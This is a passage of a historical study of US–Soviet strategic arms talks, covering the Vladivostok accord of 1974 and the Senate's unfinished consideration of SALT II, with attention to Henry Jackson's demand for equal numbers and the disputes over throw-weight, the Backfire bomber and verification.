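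American warheads posed much less of a threat to Soviet silos. Robert McNamara had chosen small ones in the 1960s. According to Schlesinger, he wanted to get past a possible Soviet missile defence by splitting the payload among many warheads, and to avoid threatening the Soviet missile force. At breakfast on 30 August 1974, Kissinger asked whether the delegation could offer Moscow more launchers in return for an American lead in MIRVed missiles. Schlesinger answered that MIRVs were "a lot of crap", because he thought extra warheads added little without accuracy and throw-weight. He singled out the Poseidon, whose small warheads could not destroy a hardened silo.

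Kissinger and Colby replied that even if the Soviets destroyed every Minuteman, American submarines and bombers could still destroy the Soviet Union, so Moscow would have no reason to try. Schlesinger did not really dispute this. He wanted to protect Minuteman because its crews could quickly change its targets, which made it the best weapon for a limited nuclear strike. The United States was then building its plans for limited war around that ability. His case for equal throw-weight was therefore partly a case for preserving the ability to fight a limited nuclear war, and anyone who thought such a war unrealistic had much less reason to accept it.

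Some in the military also doubted the threat to Minuteman. In 1972 the Joint Chiefs had thought a successful strike "extremely difficult, if not impossible", and the Air Force considered fears of one exaggerated. The new Soviet missiles weakened those judgements, but General George Brown, Moorer's successor, told Ford in September 1974 that his own war games had produced less pessimistic results than the CIA's charts.

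But by then White House officials had accepted much of the reasoning behind the worry. A briefing paper in the Ford Presidential Library's *NSC Meeting, 9/14/1974* (1974) called the Soviet lead in launchers and throw-weight acceptable in a five-year agreement, but warned that accurate Soviet MIRVs, arriving faster than the 1972 estimates projected, could turn that lead into a superior force. Jackson had told the Senate much the same thing two years earlier.

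### More MIRVs or more launchers

The Soviets were willing to trade an advantage in one category of weapons for an advantage in another, but not on terms the Americans would accept. In March 1974 Brezhnev offered to extend the Interim Agreement, which allowed the Soviet Union more launchers, and to let the United States have 1,100 MIRVed missiles to the Soviet Union's 1,000. Washington refused because this would have constrained its new Trident submarine programme while leaving Soviet plans almost untouched. In June Nixon offered a shorter extension with limits of 1,100 MIRVed missiles for the United States and 700 for the Soviet Union, and Moscow refused.

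Ford heard the choices in the Cabinet Room on 7 October. Under equal aggregates, each side might have 2,000 missiles and bombers. Under the alternative, the Soviet Union might have 2,200 missiles and bombers to the United States' 2,000, while the United States might have 1,350 MIRVed missiles to the Soviet Union's 1,050. Iklé, the arms control agency's director, had a variant that he called "equal rights unequally exercised". Each country could choose more missiles or more MIRVs, but not both, so the same rule would apply to both countries even if their forces differed.

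Schlesinger opposed trading away equal totals. He said that unequal numbers would have little support in Congress and would violate the Jackson Amendment, "which requires equal numbers". This overstated what the amendment asked for, but a US ceiling of 2,000 launchers against 2,200 for the Soviet Union would have been inferior on Jackson's reading, whatever the United States got in return.

Schlesinger did not think it would get much. Once each side had 600 or 700 MIRVed missiles, he said, another 300 were not strategically important. Brown agreed. Ford asked why the United States was building so many, and Brown answered that its missiles were much smaller. Schlesinger warned that "the average fellow on the Hill" would say the United States had accepted an unequal treaty. Ford replied that he would like to debate him on the floor of Congress. He thought he could make a good argument if the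 United States had all the launchers it needed and 300 more MIRVed missiles than the Soviets. Schlesinger said Ford could not if he went into the details, because Soviet throw-weight would allow 15,000 warheads.

Kissinger then pointed out that if 300 MIRVed missiles were not much help, 200 extra Soviet launchers could not do much harm. Schlesinger answered that more launchers gave an enemy more targets to hit and also affected perceptions. The first reason had some military merit, but 200 launchers out of more than 2,000 could not have made a large difference, so Schlesinger was mostly arguing about how the agreement would look.

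Ford also asked what use the right to more launchers was if Congress would not pay for them. Schlesinger said that the treaty would last about eleven years and should not bind a future government to inferior numbers. He thought the country could reach 2,600 for about a billion dollars a year by keeping old B-52s and Polaris missiles. Ford was not convinced that Congress would provide even that.

Later in October, Schlesinger told Ford that an agreement could aim at balance or at stability. Equal totals would achieve balance, but stability also required limits on throw-weight and warhead size. He wanted both, and his staff had a plan for equal totals of 1,700 that would have made the Soviets give up the SS-18, their new heavy missile. In *Meeting of the National Security Council*, a memo to Ford, Kissinger (1974) described equal numerical limits as an effort to achieve "nominal parity".

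Brezhnev then offered Kissinger, in Moscow, 2,400 launchers for the Soviet Union and 2,200 for the United States over ten years. He justified the difference as compensation for British and French missile submarines. Kissinger told Ford that the American programme came to only 1,976 launchers and that the extra 200 would give the Soviets no meaningful strategic advantage. He still advised Ford to press for equality because of "the adverse political reaction you might suffer".

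Brezhnev was willing to grant a US right to 2,400 in 1985 if the United States agreed not to use it. Kissinger proposed that the United States stay at 2,200 through 1983 and then have the same ceiling as the Soviet Union. In return, the Soviets would hold their MIRVed missiles to 1,120 through 1983, 200 below the eventual limit of 1,320.

### The Vladivostok terms

Ford and Brezhnev met near Vladivostok on 23 and 24 November 1974. In his memoir, excerpted by the Ford Presidential Library, Ford recalled that Schlesinger and the Joint Chiefs urged him to hold out for equal numbers but expected he would have to compromise. Kissinger told him to "hang tough" because the Soviets would eventually accept them, and they did.

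The accord was to govern a new agreement running from October 1977 to the end of 1985. The State Department's *Aide-Mémoire* set out the main terms:

- Each side could have 2,400 delivery vehicles, counting ICBM launchers, SLBM launchers and heavy bombers.
- Each side could put MIRVs on no more than 1,320 of its ICBMs and SLBMs.
- Each side could choose its own mix within the totals, except that neither could build new ICBM silos.
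- If a bomber carried air-to-surface missiles with a range over 600 kilometres, each of those missiles would count as one delivery vehicle.

Brezhnev dropped the Soviet demand for compensation for American forward-based aircraft and for British, French and Chinese nuclear weapons. He also accepted an equal total, although the Interim Agreement had given his country several hundred more missile launchers. The Americans gave up the unequal MIRV limits they had sought in June, their demand for limits on throw-weight, and a proposed ceiling of 180 new heavy missiles. They also withdrew offers to limit their own new bombers and Trident missiles. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet Foreign Minister, later wrote that Brezhnev had refused to discuss heavy missiles as long as the Americans would not discuss their nuclear weapons in Europe.

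Ford could present the Vladivostok accord to the Senate without explaining accuracy or throw-weight, because both ceilings were the same for both countries. They covered missiles and long-range bombers and left out aircraft in Europe, as Jackson had wanted in 1972. Senators could object that the ceilings were too high or limited the wrong things, but they could not object that the United States had accepted lower ceilings than the Soviet Union.

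An options paper from early 1976, held by the Ford Presidential Library, explains why this mattered even to officials who thought small differences militarily unimportant. If critics called an agreement unequal, the administration would have to argue that the difference was "phony". The paper warned that this argument came close to saying that improvements in American forces were unnecessary too, and that it would alienate the allies whom the Pentagon needed to defend its budget. The paper predicted that Ford would seek approval by joint resolution, as Nixon had, so equal numbers were appealing even without the two-thirds requirement. Donald Rumsfeld, who replaced Schlesinger in November 1975, worried about a deal that could not win approval because it lacked "simplicity or symmetry or equity".

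### What equal numbers cost

The ceilings required very little disarmament. The limit of 2,400 launchers was about 240 above the existing American force, 424 above the planned one, and about 100 below the projected Soviet force. The limit on missiles with MIRVs was 1,320, and the American programme called for 1,286: 550 Minuteman IIIs, 496 Poseidons and 240 Tridents. The CIA thought the Soviets might have about 1,000 MIRVed missiles by around 1980, so the limit would not restrict them until later, if at all.

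Ford defended the ceilings by pointing out that they were lower than estimates of what the Soviets might build without an agreement. The Nixon administration had used the same argument, with the same weakness, for SALT I. The 1976 options paper advised officials not to emphasize the argument, since it could suggest that the Soviet build-up under the agreement was no cause for concern.

An asymmetrical deal might have set lower limits. The example Kissinger gave Ford on 7 October would have allowed the two countries a combined 4,200 launchers, 2,400 of them with MIRVs. Vladivostok allowed 4,800, 2,640 of them with MIRVs. But Kissinger's figures were only an illustration, and he doubted that the Soviets would accept substantially unequal numbers of MIRVed missiles. Brezhnev offered 2,400 launchers for the Soviet Union and 2,200 for the United States, a total of 4,600. By insisting on equality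 instead, the United States gained the right to 200 more launchers, which it had no plans to build.

The accord also let the Soviet Union keep about 300 heavy missiles and fit them with MIRVs. The Soviet Union could also replace its lighter missiles with the SS-19, which, according to the options paper, had three times the throw-weight of the missile it replaced. The paper projected that total Soviet missile throw-weight would double during the agreement.

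Schlesinger accepted this with surprising calm. On 2 December he told Ford that throw-weight limits would have been better, but that the accord did "not permit them to outclass us", because the United States could build larger missiles if it needed to. This was a considerable retreat for someone who had wanted to make the Soviets reduce. It also meant that the United States could restore the balance he cared about only by building more.

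At the same meeting Kissinger boasted that the forward-based aircraft, which the accord did not count, could do great damage to the Soviet Union in a first strike. Schlesinger interrupted to say he hoped Kissinger would not use that argument publicly.

The two governments soon disagreed about what counted toward the ceiling. At Vladivostok, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Ford had offered to count ballistic missiles carried on aircraft. But the written terms referred to "air-to-surface missiles", which could also include cruise missiles, small pilotless aircraft that fly low to avoid radar. The Americans were developing these and said that the rule covered only ballistic missiles. Under the Soviet reading, 240 bombers carrying ten long-range cruise missiles each would have used up the whole American allowance of 2,400, instead of counting as 240. A year later,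 the Ford Presidential Library's *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions* still contained both governments' wordings. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, complained that the American version would allow 11,000 "free warheads".

The second dispute concerned the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber designed mainly for targets in Europe and Asia. It could reach the United States on a one-way flight, and American negotiators wanted to count it. Brezhnev said it was not an intercontinental weapon and, in Kissinger's word, "exploded" when Ford raised it in July 1975. The Pentagon's own analysts agreed that the Backfire was best suited to shorter missions, and Schlesinger considered it mainly a political problem. But leaving it out could make an equal agreement look unequal. If the Soviets had 300 Backfires outside the ceiling, critics could say the real Soviet limit was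 2,700.

If the Backfire counted, the Americans would have had to count their own FB-111 bomber, which had a similar range, and the Soviets could then have reopened the question of American aircraft in Europe. Officials tried various trades of Backfires for cruise missiles, but they had not settled either dispute by the end of Ford's presidency. Both disputes came up again when the Senate debated SALT II.

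### Jackson's influence and the Pentagon's own preferences

The Pentagon had its own reasons to want equal numbers. Laird recommended equal totals to Nixon a week before the talks began, and Moorer and Clements insisted on them throughout 1973, when no Senate vote was pending. In October 1974 Brown told Ford that equal totals, together with a downward trend, were "the basic thing we are after". All of this came after the amendment, so we can't tell from the dates alone whether these officials were responding to it. But they argued mainly about military balance and how other countries would see American strength. Schlesinger cited the amendment as one reason among several.

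Jackson also had influence inside the Pentagon's part of the talks. According to the Department of Defense history, Nixon let him choose Rowny, and senior officials considered Jackson the key figure in winning Senate approval. This makes it hard to separate what the Pentagon wanted from what Jackson wanted.

The best evidence that Congress changed the outcome is Kissinger's advice in October 1974. Brezhnev had proposed limits of 2,400 launchers for the Soviet Union and 2,200 for the United States. Kissinger thought the difference was militarily harmless, and Ford had already said he would enjoy defending a trade of launchers for MIRVs. Kissinger still recommended rejecting the unequal totals because of the reaction at home. He was worried about voters as well as Congress, so the Jackson Amendment was probably only part of the reason, but it had shown him how many senators would object.

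The Soviets also helped defeat the asymmetrical approach. Brezhnev told Kissinger that he needed the appearance of equality, and he thought the American lead in warheads made that impossible. His government had refused a limit of 700 MIRVed missiles against 1,100 for the United States, just as the Americans were unwilling to accept fewer launchers than the Soviets. A deal that left each side visibly behind in something would have been hard to sell in either capital.

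The amendment's clearest effect was probably on which American demand survived. The Pentagon had asked for equal totals and for limits on Soviet throw-weight, and Moscow resisted both. Ford could return without throw-weight limits and still satisfy the amendment's wording. If he had accepted 200 fewer launchers in exchange for Soviet cuts in heavy missiles, he might have done more to protect the Minuteman force, but he would have had to explain to the Senate why a lower American total was not inferior.

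## Why SALT II never reached a Senate vote

President Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty in Vienna on 18 June 1979, and Carter sent it to the Senate four days later. Its main ceilings were the same for both countries, as Henry Jackson had asked in 1972, yet Jackson led the opposition. *Carter has uphill fight ahead over S.A.L.T. II*, a May 1979 newspaper report on Papers Past, said he had already rejected the treaty as "substantially unequal" and impossible to verify. Senate committees spent half a year on the treaty, but the full Senate never voted on it.

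### Carter's deep cuts and Jackson's advice

Carter inherited a nearly finished treaty in January 1977. Ford and Brezhnev had settled the main ceilings at Vladivostok, but disputes over the Backfire bomber and cruise missiles remained. Carter wanted much lower numbers. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* to its volume on SALT II quotes him as saying he was "wiping the slate clean of the packages Kissinger put forward".

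Jackson also wanted a different treaty. He sent Carter a memorandum on the subject on 15 February, according to the document list in the National Security Archive's *SALT II and the Growth of Mistrust*. In *The Politics of Arms Control and the Strategic Balance*, a 1982 study for the RAND Corporation, Alan Platt reports that the administration built several of Jackson's recommendations into the proposal it took to Moscow that March, partly to win his support.

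The proposal would have lowered the ceiling on missiles and bombers from 2,400 to between 1,800 and 2,000. It would also have cut the Soviet heavy missile force from 308 to 150 and limited each side to 550 land-based missiles with MIRVs, the number the United States already had. The United States would have given up its planned ICBM, the MX, but the Soviet Union would have had to dismantle far more of what it had already built.

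Secretary of State Cyrus Vance also brought a second offer, closer to the Vladivostok terms, and Brezhnev refused both. Matthew Oyos points out in *American Diplomacy* that Carter had announced his proposals publicly before the Soviets received them, which made them look like propaganda. Brezhnev also resented Carter's criticism of the Soviet human rights record and did not want to discard an agreement that had taken years to reach.

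The negotiators went back to numbers close to those agreed at Vladivostok. Platt says every later proposal compared badly with Carter's March proposal. Jackson could now describe the treaty as a retreat from Carter's standard as well as his own.

Accounts differ on how much attention the Carter administration gave Jackson. Platt thinks it gave him too much. Vance promised to meet Jackson's arms control subcommittee every two weeks, and Carter kept Jackson's choice, Edward Rowny, on the delegation. But Stephen Croker, in *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* (1980), a study he wrote as an Air Force colonel at a State Department seminar, says Jackson found that his advice was ignored. Croker writes that Carter's officials and Jackson seem to have given up on each other after October 1977, when the *New York Times* published secret details that the administration had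 not given the senators. Both accounts may be right, since Carter proposed several of Jackson's ideas to Moscow but dropped them when Brezhnev said no.

The Senate had also given Carter an early warning. In March 1977 it confirmed Paul Warnke as chief SALT negotiator by only 58 to 40, after critics argued that he would not be tough enough with the Soviets. Platt notes that the 40 votes against him were six more than opponents would need to defeat a treaty.

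### What the treaty allowed

The treaty was to last until the end of 1985. The two governments also signed a protocol that ran only to the end of 1981. The last two columns of the table show the figures they exchanged for their existing forces.

| What the treaty limited | Ceiling for each side | United States, June 1979 | Soviet Union, June 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981 | 2,283 | 2,504 |
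| MIRVed missiles, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 | 1,049 | 752 |
| MIRVed missiles on land and at sea | 1,200 | 1,046 | 752 |
| MIRVed ICBMs | 820 | 550 | 608 |
| Heavy ICBMs | no new launchers | 0 | 308 |

The Vladivostok accord had contained only the 2,400 and 1,320 ceilings. SALT II added the lower ones, and the reduction to 2,250 would have made the Soviet Union dismantle about 250 launchers and bombers, a tenth of its force. The United States would have had to remove only 33, and could have done so by scrapping old B-52s already in storage.

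The treaty also barred each side from putting more warheads on an existing type of ICBM than it had already tested on that type. Each side could introduce one new type of ICBM, as long as it was not a heavy one and carried no more than ten warheads. The United States reserved its one new type for the MX.

### Heavy missiles and American silos

Jackson's charge of inequality was strongest on heavy missiles, the last row of the table. The treaty barred both sides from building new launchers for them, so the Soviet Union could keep its 308 and the United States could have none. Jackson could quote the wording of his 1972 amendment against this lower limit for the United States. But he had also said in the 1972 debate that each side should be free to choose its own mix, and by that reading the equal total was enough.

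His military argument did not depend on the wording. The SS-18, the heavy missile the Soviets were then deploying, could carry ten warheads, so the 308 heavy missiles could carry 3,080, nearly three for each of the 1,054 American ICBM silos. If the Soviets filled the rest of their allowance of 820 MIRVed ICBMs with the six-warhead SS-19, they would have more than 6,000 land-based warheads. The 550 American Minuteman IIIs carried three each, or 1,650 in total.

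In 1972 critics of SALT I complained most loudly about the Soviet lead in launchers. Once SALT II made the overall launcher totals equal, the critics turned to throw-weight and to the number of warheads accurate and powerful enough to destroy a silo. The Soviets were ahead in throw-weight and gaining quickly in accuracy. The treaty's supporters preferred to count all warheads, of which the United States still had about 9,000 to the Soviet Union's 5,000. But most of the American warheads were on submarines and could not destroy silos.

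The change of argument was not merely opportunistic, because Jackson had worried about throw-weight since 1972, although he had never put it into his amendment. Three presidents had negotiated toward equal launcher totals, but by the time Carter secured them, the people who had asked for them were no longer satisfied with them.

The Committee on the Present Danger, which former officials and academics founded in 1976 to warn of a Soviet military build-up, did much to explain this danger to the public. Its best-known expert was Paul Nitze, who had served on the American delegation at both rounds of SALT. His argument went roughly like this:

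1. The Soviet Union could destroy most American ICBMs with only part of its own force.
2. The President would still have submarines and bombers, but these were mainly useful against cities and other targets that were not heavily protected.
3. If he attacked Soviet cities, the Soviets would destroy American ones with the missiles they had kept back, so he might decide not to retaliate.
4. Soviet leaders would know this and would take more risks in a crisis, without ever firing a missile.

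The third step is the weakest, because Soviet leaders would have had to bet their country on an American President doing nothing after thousands of nuclear explosions on American soil. But the fourth step could still work if both governments merely believed the first three, and many critics cared most about the fourth. In testimony quoted by Oyos, Daniel Graham, a retired general, told a Senate subcommittee that as the Soviet advantage grew, the United States would be the one "deterred from acting".

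The administration did not deny that American silos were becoming vulnerable, but it argued that the treaty had not caused the problem and that rejecting it would free the Soviets to add warheads without removing a single SS-18. Officials thought an SS-18 could carry 20 or more. The Pentagon had no plans to build the heavy missiles that the United States lacked, and the MX could carry ten warheads without being classed as heavy. According to NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets rejected bigger cuts, say treaty advocates*, officials told the Foreign Relations Committee that Moscow had refused deeper reductions and that they hoped to get them in SALT III.

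These were good answers to the claim that the treaty made things worse, but they were much less persuasive to someone who expected seven years of negotiation to bring an improvement. Platt writes that opponents also worried that ratification would lull the country into a false sense of security and stop it from building new weapons.

Carter's plan for the MX missile connected the treaty to the silo problem. In September 1979 he proposed to move 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters so that the Soviets would not know which shelters were empty. To be fairly sure of destroying every shelter, the Soviets would need two warheads for each, or 9,200, well above the roughly 6,000 that the treaty allowed them on land-based missiles. Without a limit on warheads, they could build enough. The administration could argue that the MX plan would work only with SALT II's limits. But the treaty would expire in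 1985, before the first MX was due to enter service, so the argument depended on a later treaty that nobody had negotiated.

### The Backfire

The Soviet Backfire bomber was a smaller military problem that caused a great deal of political trouble. American officials agreed, as they had under Ford, that it was mainly meant for shorter missions, but Croker describes a dispute over its range and how much that mattered. The CIA estimated a much shorter range than the Defense Intelligence Agency did. The Joint Chiefs consistently wanted to count the bomber because of what it could do, while most civilian agencies stressed how the Soviets were likely to use it.

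The treaty did not cover the Backfire bomber. Brezhnev gave Carter a statement in Vienna that the Soviet Union did not intend to give the aircraft the ability to operate at intercontinental range or to increase its reach by refuelling it in flight. When the Americans pressed him on the production rate, Brezhnev confirmed a rate of 30 a year and called this "another Soviet concession!"

Lawyers in the Senate disliked the Soviet statement on the Backfire bomber. It promised not to give the aircraft an ability it already had, and the Backfire had carried a refuelling probe since its first production version. The senators' English text had no Soviet signature, and Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko had said in Vienna that American interpretations of the statement did not bind Moscow. Many senators disagreed with the State Department's view that the promise was legally binding.

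The number of Backfire bombers was also a concern. A House Armed Services Committee panel, which had no vote on the treaty but held its own hearings, expected the Soviet Union to have about 400 by 1985. It estimated that they would increase the explosive power the Soviet Union could deliver by 25 to 30 percent. None would count toward the Soviet ceiling of 2,250.

Officials gave Croker a fairly convincing answer. If the Soviets had to count the Backfire, they would have to scrap another weapon for each one, and would again demand limits on American aircraft in Europe, where the United States had more to lose. The United States also had the right to build a similar bomber. The Backfire was too slow for a surprise attack, so in a nuclear war it would arrive after the missiles and, as Pentagon officials put it, "make the rubble bounce".

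But a senator could not easily explain this to voters, who could readily understand that the treaty did not count a Soviet bomber able to reach the United States. Carl Levin of Michigan, who supported the treaty, worried about having to defend the arrangement at home. Croker concludes that opponents used the Backfire because the issue was easy to grasp and because senators would find it hard to vote against an amendment to count the bomber. Such an amendment would also have killed the treaty, since the Soviets would have refused it.

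### Cruise missiles and the lost posts in Iran

Carter got much of what Ford had wanted on cruise missiles. Under SALT II, a bomber carrying them counted as one delivery vehicle. The 1,320 ceiling left room for 120 such bombers even if the United States built all the MIRVed missiles it was allowed.

Critics objected more to the protocol, which barred both sides from deploying land- or sea-based cruise missiles with ranges over 600 kilometres until the end of 1981. The United States was well ahead in this technology, and John Tower of Texas told Time, in *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact*, that the treaty let the Soviets improve their weapons and overcome American technological superiority. Jackson had made much the same point about MIRVs in 1972. Opponents also feared that a temporary ban would be hard to end once Moscow and the public were used to it.

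The administration answered that the ban allowed testing and would expire before the missiles were ready. It was right about the timing, as the first American ground-launched cruise missiles arrived in Europe in late 1983.

A different group of senators worried about verification. The United States had used listening posts in northern Iran to pick up the signals Soviet missiles sent during test flights, which helped analysts work out the missiles' size and how many warheads they carried. It lost the posts in early 1979 after the Iranian revolution. Satellites could still count silos, as they had under SALT I, but SALT II also limited warheads and changes to existing missiles, which were harder to check from space.

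The treaty's drafters had tried to make this easier. If either side tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed. Neither side could encrypt test signals if doing so impeded verification. (This left room for argument about which signals mattered, and the two governments argued about it for years.)

Malcolm Toon, the American ambassador in Moscow, was a useful witness because he had withheld his support until he saw the intelligence. He told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in July that, after his briefings, he was satisfied that the United States would detect any violation large enough to affect the strategic balance (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *The SALT II Treaty*, 1979). This was a narrower claim than that it would detect every violation. According to Platt, the Senate Intelligence Committee also reached generally favourable conclusions.

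In November 1977, John Glenn of Ohio, a Democrat and former astronaut, asked the administration for a simple chart showing how well it could verify each limit. A mid-level official gave it to him in June 1978, when the agencies still disagreed about some of the entries. Glenn eventually opposed the treaty, partly because of verification. The loss of the Iranian posts gave him a serious reason to do so, but the administration's handling of his request had already made him doubt its judgement.

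### What the committees decided

The Foreign Relations Committee opened its hearings in July under Frank Church, who had opposed Jackson's amendment in 1972. He wanted the committee to examine the treaty more thoroughly than it had examined the Panama Canal treaties the year before, and had hired arms control specialists to help. The administration would accept conditions on the Senate's consent but not changes to the text. Toon warned that amendments could reopen issues already settled in America's favour, and that Brezhnev and Gromyko meant it when they said they would not renegotiate.

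According to Croker, the committee sorted its conditions by how far they involved the Soviet Union. Some bound only the President, others had to go to Moscow as formal American statements, and the most demanding could take effect only if the Soviets explicitly agreed.

The committee addressed the Soviet Backfire bomber in three ways. It would require the Soviets to agree that Brezhnev's statement about the bomber was legally binding. It would require the United States to notify them that a significant improvement in the bomber's range or payload would justify American withdrawal. It also endorsed, for American purposes, a policy of refusing to limit nuclear weapons in Europe in SALT III unless the Soviets limited theirs. The committee rejected an amendment that would have counted each Backfire as three-quarters of a delivery vehicle and each American FB-111 as half of one.

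On 9 November the committee voted 9 to 6 to recommend the treaty, and it published its report ten days later. Two Democrats, Glenn and Richard Stone of Florida, voted against the treaty, as did Howard Baker, the Republican leader. The nine votes in favour were 60 percent of the committee, less than the two-thirds the treaty would need in the full Senate.

The Armed Services Committee had no formal role, but many of its members were sceptical and Jackson was among the most senior. In December it voted 10 to 0 to report that the treaty, as it stood, was not in the interest of American security. Seven members voted "present", arguing that the committee could hold hearings but should not report on another committee's treaty. The vote therefore overstated the opposition, because Croker thought that at least some of these seven, out of 17 members in all, were open to the treaty.

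Many military officers were lukewarm rather than hostile. The Joint Chiefs called the treaty "a modest but useful step". Russell Dougherty, a former head of Strategic Air Command, told the Foreign Relations Committee that he disliked that the treaty excluded the Backfire, and that he could not rule out that better negotiators would have got a better agreement. But "we didn't negotiate a better one, we negotiated this one", he said, in testimony that Croker quotes.

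### The price in defence spending

Several uncommitted senators cared less about the treaty's details than about what the country would do alongside it. Sam Nunn of Georgia, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, was close to neutral on SALT II and considered the Backfire bomber a minor issue. Croker reports that Nunn would not support the treaty unless Carter committed to increasing defence spending by about 5 percent a year for five years.

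Kissinger made a similar argument when he testified on 31 July. He had helped negotiate the treaty's main ceilings, and he wanted the Senate to make its consent conditional on a larger defence programme rather than reject the treaty. Carter had already promised the NATO allies that he would increase defence spending by about 3 percent a year after inflation. In September a majority of the Senate voted for 5 percent in each of the following two budget years.

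Carter met most of the demands for higher defense spending. He had approved full development of the MX missile in June, shortly before the Vienna summit, and on 12 December he announced a five-year plan to increase defense spending by an average of more than 4.5 percent a year. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, his administration had been saying since the spring that it would need its planned increases even with SALT II, and many more without it.

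Carter intended the MX missile and the larger defense budget to win over senators like Nunn, but they made the treaty harder to accept for some of the strongest supporters of arms control. George McGovern of South Dakota and Mark Hatfield of Oregon had doubts about an agreement that allowed high ceilings and a new missile. Platt lists them among several senators who might naturally have supported SALT II had the administration not discouraged them by presenting it as a small step towards better agreements. Carter needed 67 votes and could not reach that number if he lost a supporter for each one he gained.

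On 17 December, five days after the spending announcement, Carter (1979) replied to a group of senators that included Nunn, John Warner of Virginia and Lloyd Bentsen of Texas. They had written to him praising his defence plan but objecting to the treaty and to the shift in the military balance. In his reply, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Letter to 19 Members of the Senate*, Carter offered to start meetings soon and said he was confident of finding common ground.

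### From the Cuban brigade to Afghanistan

By then the treaty was well behind schedule. In July, *S.A.L.T. push in Senate* (The Press, 1979) reported that the Senate expected to take it up by October. At the end of August, Church announced that American intelligence had found a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba. He faced a difficult re-election in Idaho and did not want to look soft on Moscow. Carter said the situation was unacceptable, the Soviets refused to remove the troops, and on 1 October Carter more or less accepted that they would stay. Soviet soldiers, it turned out, had been in Cuba since the early 1960s.

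The brigade had nothing to do with strategic missiles, but the dispute took up most of September and made Carter look weak. On 4 November, five days before the committee vote, Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. The Soviets were not responsible for the seizure, but it dominated the news and Carter's attention just as he needed to campaign for the treaty.

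*Delay on SALT* (Southerland, 1980) reports that Carter had hoped for a floor debate early in 1980 and a vote in the spring. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in the last week of December 1979, and on 3 January Carter wrote to Robert Byrd, the Senate majority leader, to ask him to delay consideration of the treaty. The White House (1980) said ratification was still in the national interest but that the invasion had made consideration "inappropriate at this time". Carter did not withdraw the treaty, which stayed on the Senate's calendar.

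### Whether the votes were there

Many people at the time blamed the treaty's failure on the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, which Carter gave as his reason for delaying the vote. Others thought he had used the invasion to avoid a defeat in the Senate. Mohr (1980) reported in the *New York Times* article *Arms Pact Outlook Called Dim Anyway* that Ronald Reagan, then running for the Republican nomination, immediately accused Carter of this.

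The vote counts mostly support those who doubt that SALT II would have passed. As the administration began its campaign in 1979, Alan Cranston of California, the Democratic whip and a supporter of the treaty, told *Time* that 40 senators were strongly in favour, ten leaned in favour, 20 were undecided, ten were probably against and 20 were firmly opposed. If everyone followed those leanings, Carter needed 17 of the undecided senators, while his opponents needed only four to block the treaty. According to a report held by Papers Past, Byrd said in July that the treaty would fall short if the Senate voted that day. Mohr wrote that informal polls of uncommitted senators had shown that defeat was a serious possibility even before the crises in Iran and Afghanistan.

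In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Edward L. Rowny*, a career interview, Rowny recalled about 55 votes in favour and said the treaty had been "dead in the water" for months before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. His figure needs some caution because he had retired to oppose the treaty and was speaking years later, but it is fairly close to that of Cranston, who wanted the treaty to pass.

Croker goes further than any of them, writing that Carter asked the Senate leaders to move the treaty to the bottom of the calendar soon after the November committee report, because he lacked the votes and not because of Cuba or Afghanistan. But Carter's public request came only in January, after the invasion, and in mid-December he was still arranging meetings with doubtful senators. Croker may have been describing an earlier private request, or may have misdated the public one. Either way, he was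 writing at the State Department within months of the events and had interviewed people who worked on the treaty.

None of this proves that SALT II would have lost a vote in the spring of 1980. If Rowny's count of 55 votes for the treaty was right, and included none of the 19 senators who wrote to Carter, Carter needed 12 of the 19. They were asking for meetings and had welcomed his defence plan, which senators who have made up their minds don't usually do. But at least two of them, Stone and S. I. Hayakawa of California, had already voted against the treaty in committee. Oyos considers the outcome too close to call by December, which seems a little generous to the treaty. It was short of votes, and finding them was difficult but possible until the invasion ended that chance.

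Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, later said the Senate would "probably" have approved the treaty if the negotiators had finished eight to twelve months sooner. Carter had spent 1977 and 1978 on the deep cuts proposal, the Panama Canal treaties and the opening of full relations with China, all of which slowed or complicated SALT.

Public support for the agreement also fell, from 72 percent in April 1979 to 43 percent in September, according to NBC and Associated Press polls cited by Platt. In July 1978 more respondents to a Harris poll wanted the United States to be as strong as the Soviet Union than wanted it to be stronger. By October 1979, 49 percent thought it had to be stronger and 43 percent preferred equality. Jackson's amendment had asked only that the United States not be inferior, and equal ceilings could not satisfy people who wanted it to be stronger.

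Platt blames the administration's political mistakes more than the treaty or Soviet behaviour. His best example is Baker, who might have brought eight to ten moderate Republicans with him. The administration did not consult Baker for about half of 1977. In 1978, after Baker had taken a political risk by voting for the Panama Canal treaties, Carter campaigned for his opponent in Tennessee. In spring 1979 Baker offered to act as an "honest broker" with sceptical senators, and the White House declined. But Baker also had real objections to the treaty and wanted to be president. If he had supported it and brought ten others, Rowny's count of 55 votes would have risen to 66, one short of the two-thirds needed.

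### Observing a treaty the Senate had not approved

Carter said he would keep to the treaty's terms anyway, as long as the Soviets did. Reagan called the treaty fatally flawed and defeated Carter in November 1980, but in 1982 he adopted nearly the same policy, under which the United States would not undercut the agreement if the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. The limits did not constrain his early weapons programmes, and the Soviets had active production lines and could have expanded their forces faster without the limits.

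In June 1982 the Foreign Relations Committee, with the administration's backing, approved a joint resolution pledging the United States not to undercut SALT II. This angered some of Reagan's own supporters. *Senators challenge president on SALT* (St. John 1982), in the *Washington Times*, reported that four senators had written to Reagan in protest. Opponents called the measure de facto ratification. A joint resolution, which Nixon had used for the Interim Agreement, would have given the treaty a kind of approval without the 67 votes that Carter could not get.

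Observing the treaty without ratifying it favoured Moscow in one important way. Because the treaty never entered into force, the Soviet Union did not cut its launchers and bombers to 2,250. It kept about 2,500, the number that had alarmed American critics, while the United States remained well below the ceiling. The Soviets did retire older missiles as they deployed new ones, but the Reagan administration accused them of violating other terms, mainly by encrypting test signals and developing a second new type of ICBM.

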